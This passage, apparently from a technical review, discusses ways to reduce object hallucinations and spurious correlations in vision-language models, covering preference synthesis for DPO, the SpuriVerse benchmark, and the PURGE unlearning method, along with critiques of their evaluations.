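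The result of direct preference optimization (DPO) depends heavily on the preference pairs. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) have the model describe an image several times. An image generator draws a picture from each description, and a larger VLM lists what each picture has in common with the original. The model then writes eight new descriptions using the combined list as a guide, and the larger VLM pairs the best grounded description with the worst grounded. The model doesn't receive the list during DPO or in later use.

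This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with hallucinations from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench. Pairs made without the list achieved most of the reduction in a combined hallucination score, lowering it from 25.2 to 7.1, compared with 3.7 for pairs made with the list. The gains were much smaller for newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score fell from 9.5 to 8.2, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 8.7 to 6.8.

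Preference training doesn't always preserve other abilities. RLAIF-V, an earlier method in the same comparison, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 8.6%, but the model's score on CV-Bench, a general visual test, dropped from 61.9% to 42.4%. Nam and Jeong's method raised that score to 64.4%. Their main results don't report the share of real objects that the descriptions mention, so part of the fall in hallucinations could come from more cautious descriptions. They also don't report a separate counting score. The larger VLM could also prefer a false description of surfers if surfboards mislead it too.

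### SpuriVerse and cues the model has not seen

Training on surfboards and people would be of limited use if it corrected only that pair. Yang and colleagues used their SpuriVerse collection to test whether the benefit extends to other cues. It consists of the 124 correlations described earlier, which came from GPT-4o's errors on four existing tests with 55,911 questions in total.

Each correlation comes with the original question and image, plus the ten generated images that contain the cue. People checked that the generated images matched their descriptions. About a third of the correlations involve objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles that lead a model to report that a walking person is skiing. A slightly larger group involves a prominent object that draws the answer away from the object the question is about.

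Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows six of them, with ordinary questions from the same four sources for comparison.

| Model | Original errors | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
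| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scores very low on the original errors partly because the researchers selected questions it had answered wrongly. The other models' scores below random guessing are more informative, because they suggest that the same cues mislead many models. The gap between scores on these questions and on ordinary ones still overstates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions are different and include many that GPT-4o found easy. A fairer comparison would use the generated images without the cue, but the results table omits them.

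Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Telling the model to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them worked better. This raised accuracy on the original errors from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about two points.

This seems to conflict with the SpurLens tests, where warnings about misleading cues didn't solve the problem. One reason may be that SpuriVerse contains questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Any prompt that makes a model abandon its usual choice has a good chance of helping on such questions.

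For the training experiment, Yang and colleagues split the correlations as well as the images between training and testing, so that every cue in the test was new to the model. This left about 25 correlations for testing.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-11B, original errors | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original errors | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
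| No further training | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original errors | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The improvement carried over to new correlations, and training on ordinary questions can't explain it. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points when the models trained only on generated images with cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene and lost accuracy because they had been relying on shortcuts.

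The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every generated training image, the answer the cue suggests is wrong. A model could do well by rejecting the most obvious option, which would raise its score on new misleading questions and lower it on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary questions to training reduced the drop on ordinary questions, but also the gain on misleading ones. A better test would include the same cues in images where the obvious answer is right, such as an umbrella in the rain. The results don't separate errors about presence from errors in counting, or false reports from missed objects.

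### Unlearning an association

Unlearning trains a model to stop giving certain answers while preserving others. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* applies it to objects and their usual surroundings with a method called PURGE. The method needs a "retain" set of examples to preserve and a "forget" set of examples to suppress, and the researchers tried three ways of making them:

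- PURGE-D cuts each photograph into the object alone (retain) and the background alone (forget).
- PURGE-H asks the model about photographs with and without the object, then puts its correct answers in the retain set and its errors in the forget set.
- PURGE-M retains photographs that show the object without the cue and forgets those that show the cue without the object.

For the beach, PURGE-M would retain "yes" for people without surfboards and suppress "yes" for surfboards without people. The most successful training objective was usually negative preference optimisation:

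loss = −average of log P(retain answer) + (2λ/β) × average of log(1 + (P(forget answer) / P₀(forget answer))^β)

λ sets the strength of the forgetting, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes. The first term keeps the retained answers likely. The second term falls as the unwanted "yes" becomes less likely than it was before training, and approaches zero once that answer is very unlikely. Training adjusts the language model and, in two of the three VLMs, the connecting network, but leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

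PURGE-M leaves out photographs with both people and surfboards, so every training image with a surfboard trains the model to suppress "yes". The model could therefore learn the opposite shortcut and deny that people are present whenever it detects a surfboard. The test included images with people only, surfboards only, both and neither. Overall accuracy rose from 62.7% to 82.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.8% to 77.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 46.3% to 62.8% and from 47.5% to 59.2%, respectively. The models did not simply reverse the shortcut, but they still got about 40% of their worst group wrong.

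On the original photographs in Causal-HalBench, PURGE-M reduced false reports of absent companion objects from 16.8% to 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 23.4% to 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models also recognised more of the companion objects that were present.

Recognition also rose on POPE's random questions, from 80.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 54.5% to 96.2% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. In a separate comparison on 4,000 POPE questions, PURGE-M corrected 940 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong.

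Qwen3-VL-8B's 99.6% accuracy on POPE is suspiciously high, because Neuhaus and Hein found so many wrong labels that a model with perfect vision would agree with the official answers only about 95% of the time. PURGE trains on COCO photographs, so the model may have learned the annotators' habits or been trained on some of the test photographs. LLaVA's starting accuracy of 67.2% is suspiciously low, given that the older LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% on random questions in the tests by Yin, Si and Wang.

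PURGE improved scores on MMHal, where counting appears only as one category. It trains on questions about whether an object is present, not how many there are. Alghisi and colleagues trained for counting by adjusting the output layer, but all their test photographs contained at least two of the objects. To apply PURGE to the beach error, developers could add "How many people are there?" to the forget set and suppress every number above zero for empty beaches. They would also need to retain correct counts for beaches with people, including people with surfboards, so that the model didn't learn to answer "zero" whenever it detected a surfboard.
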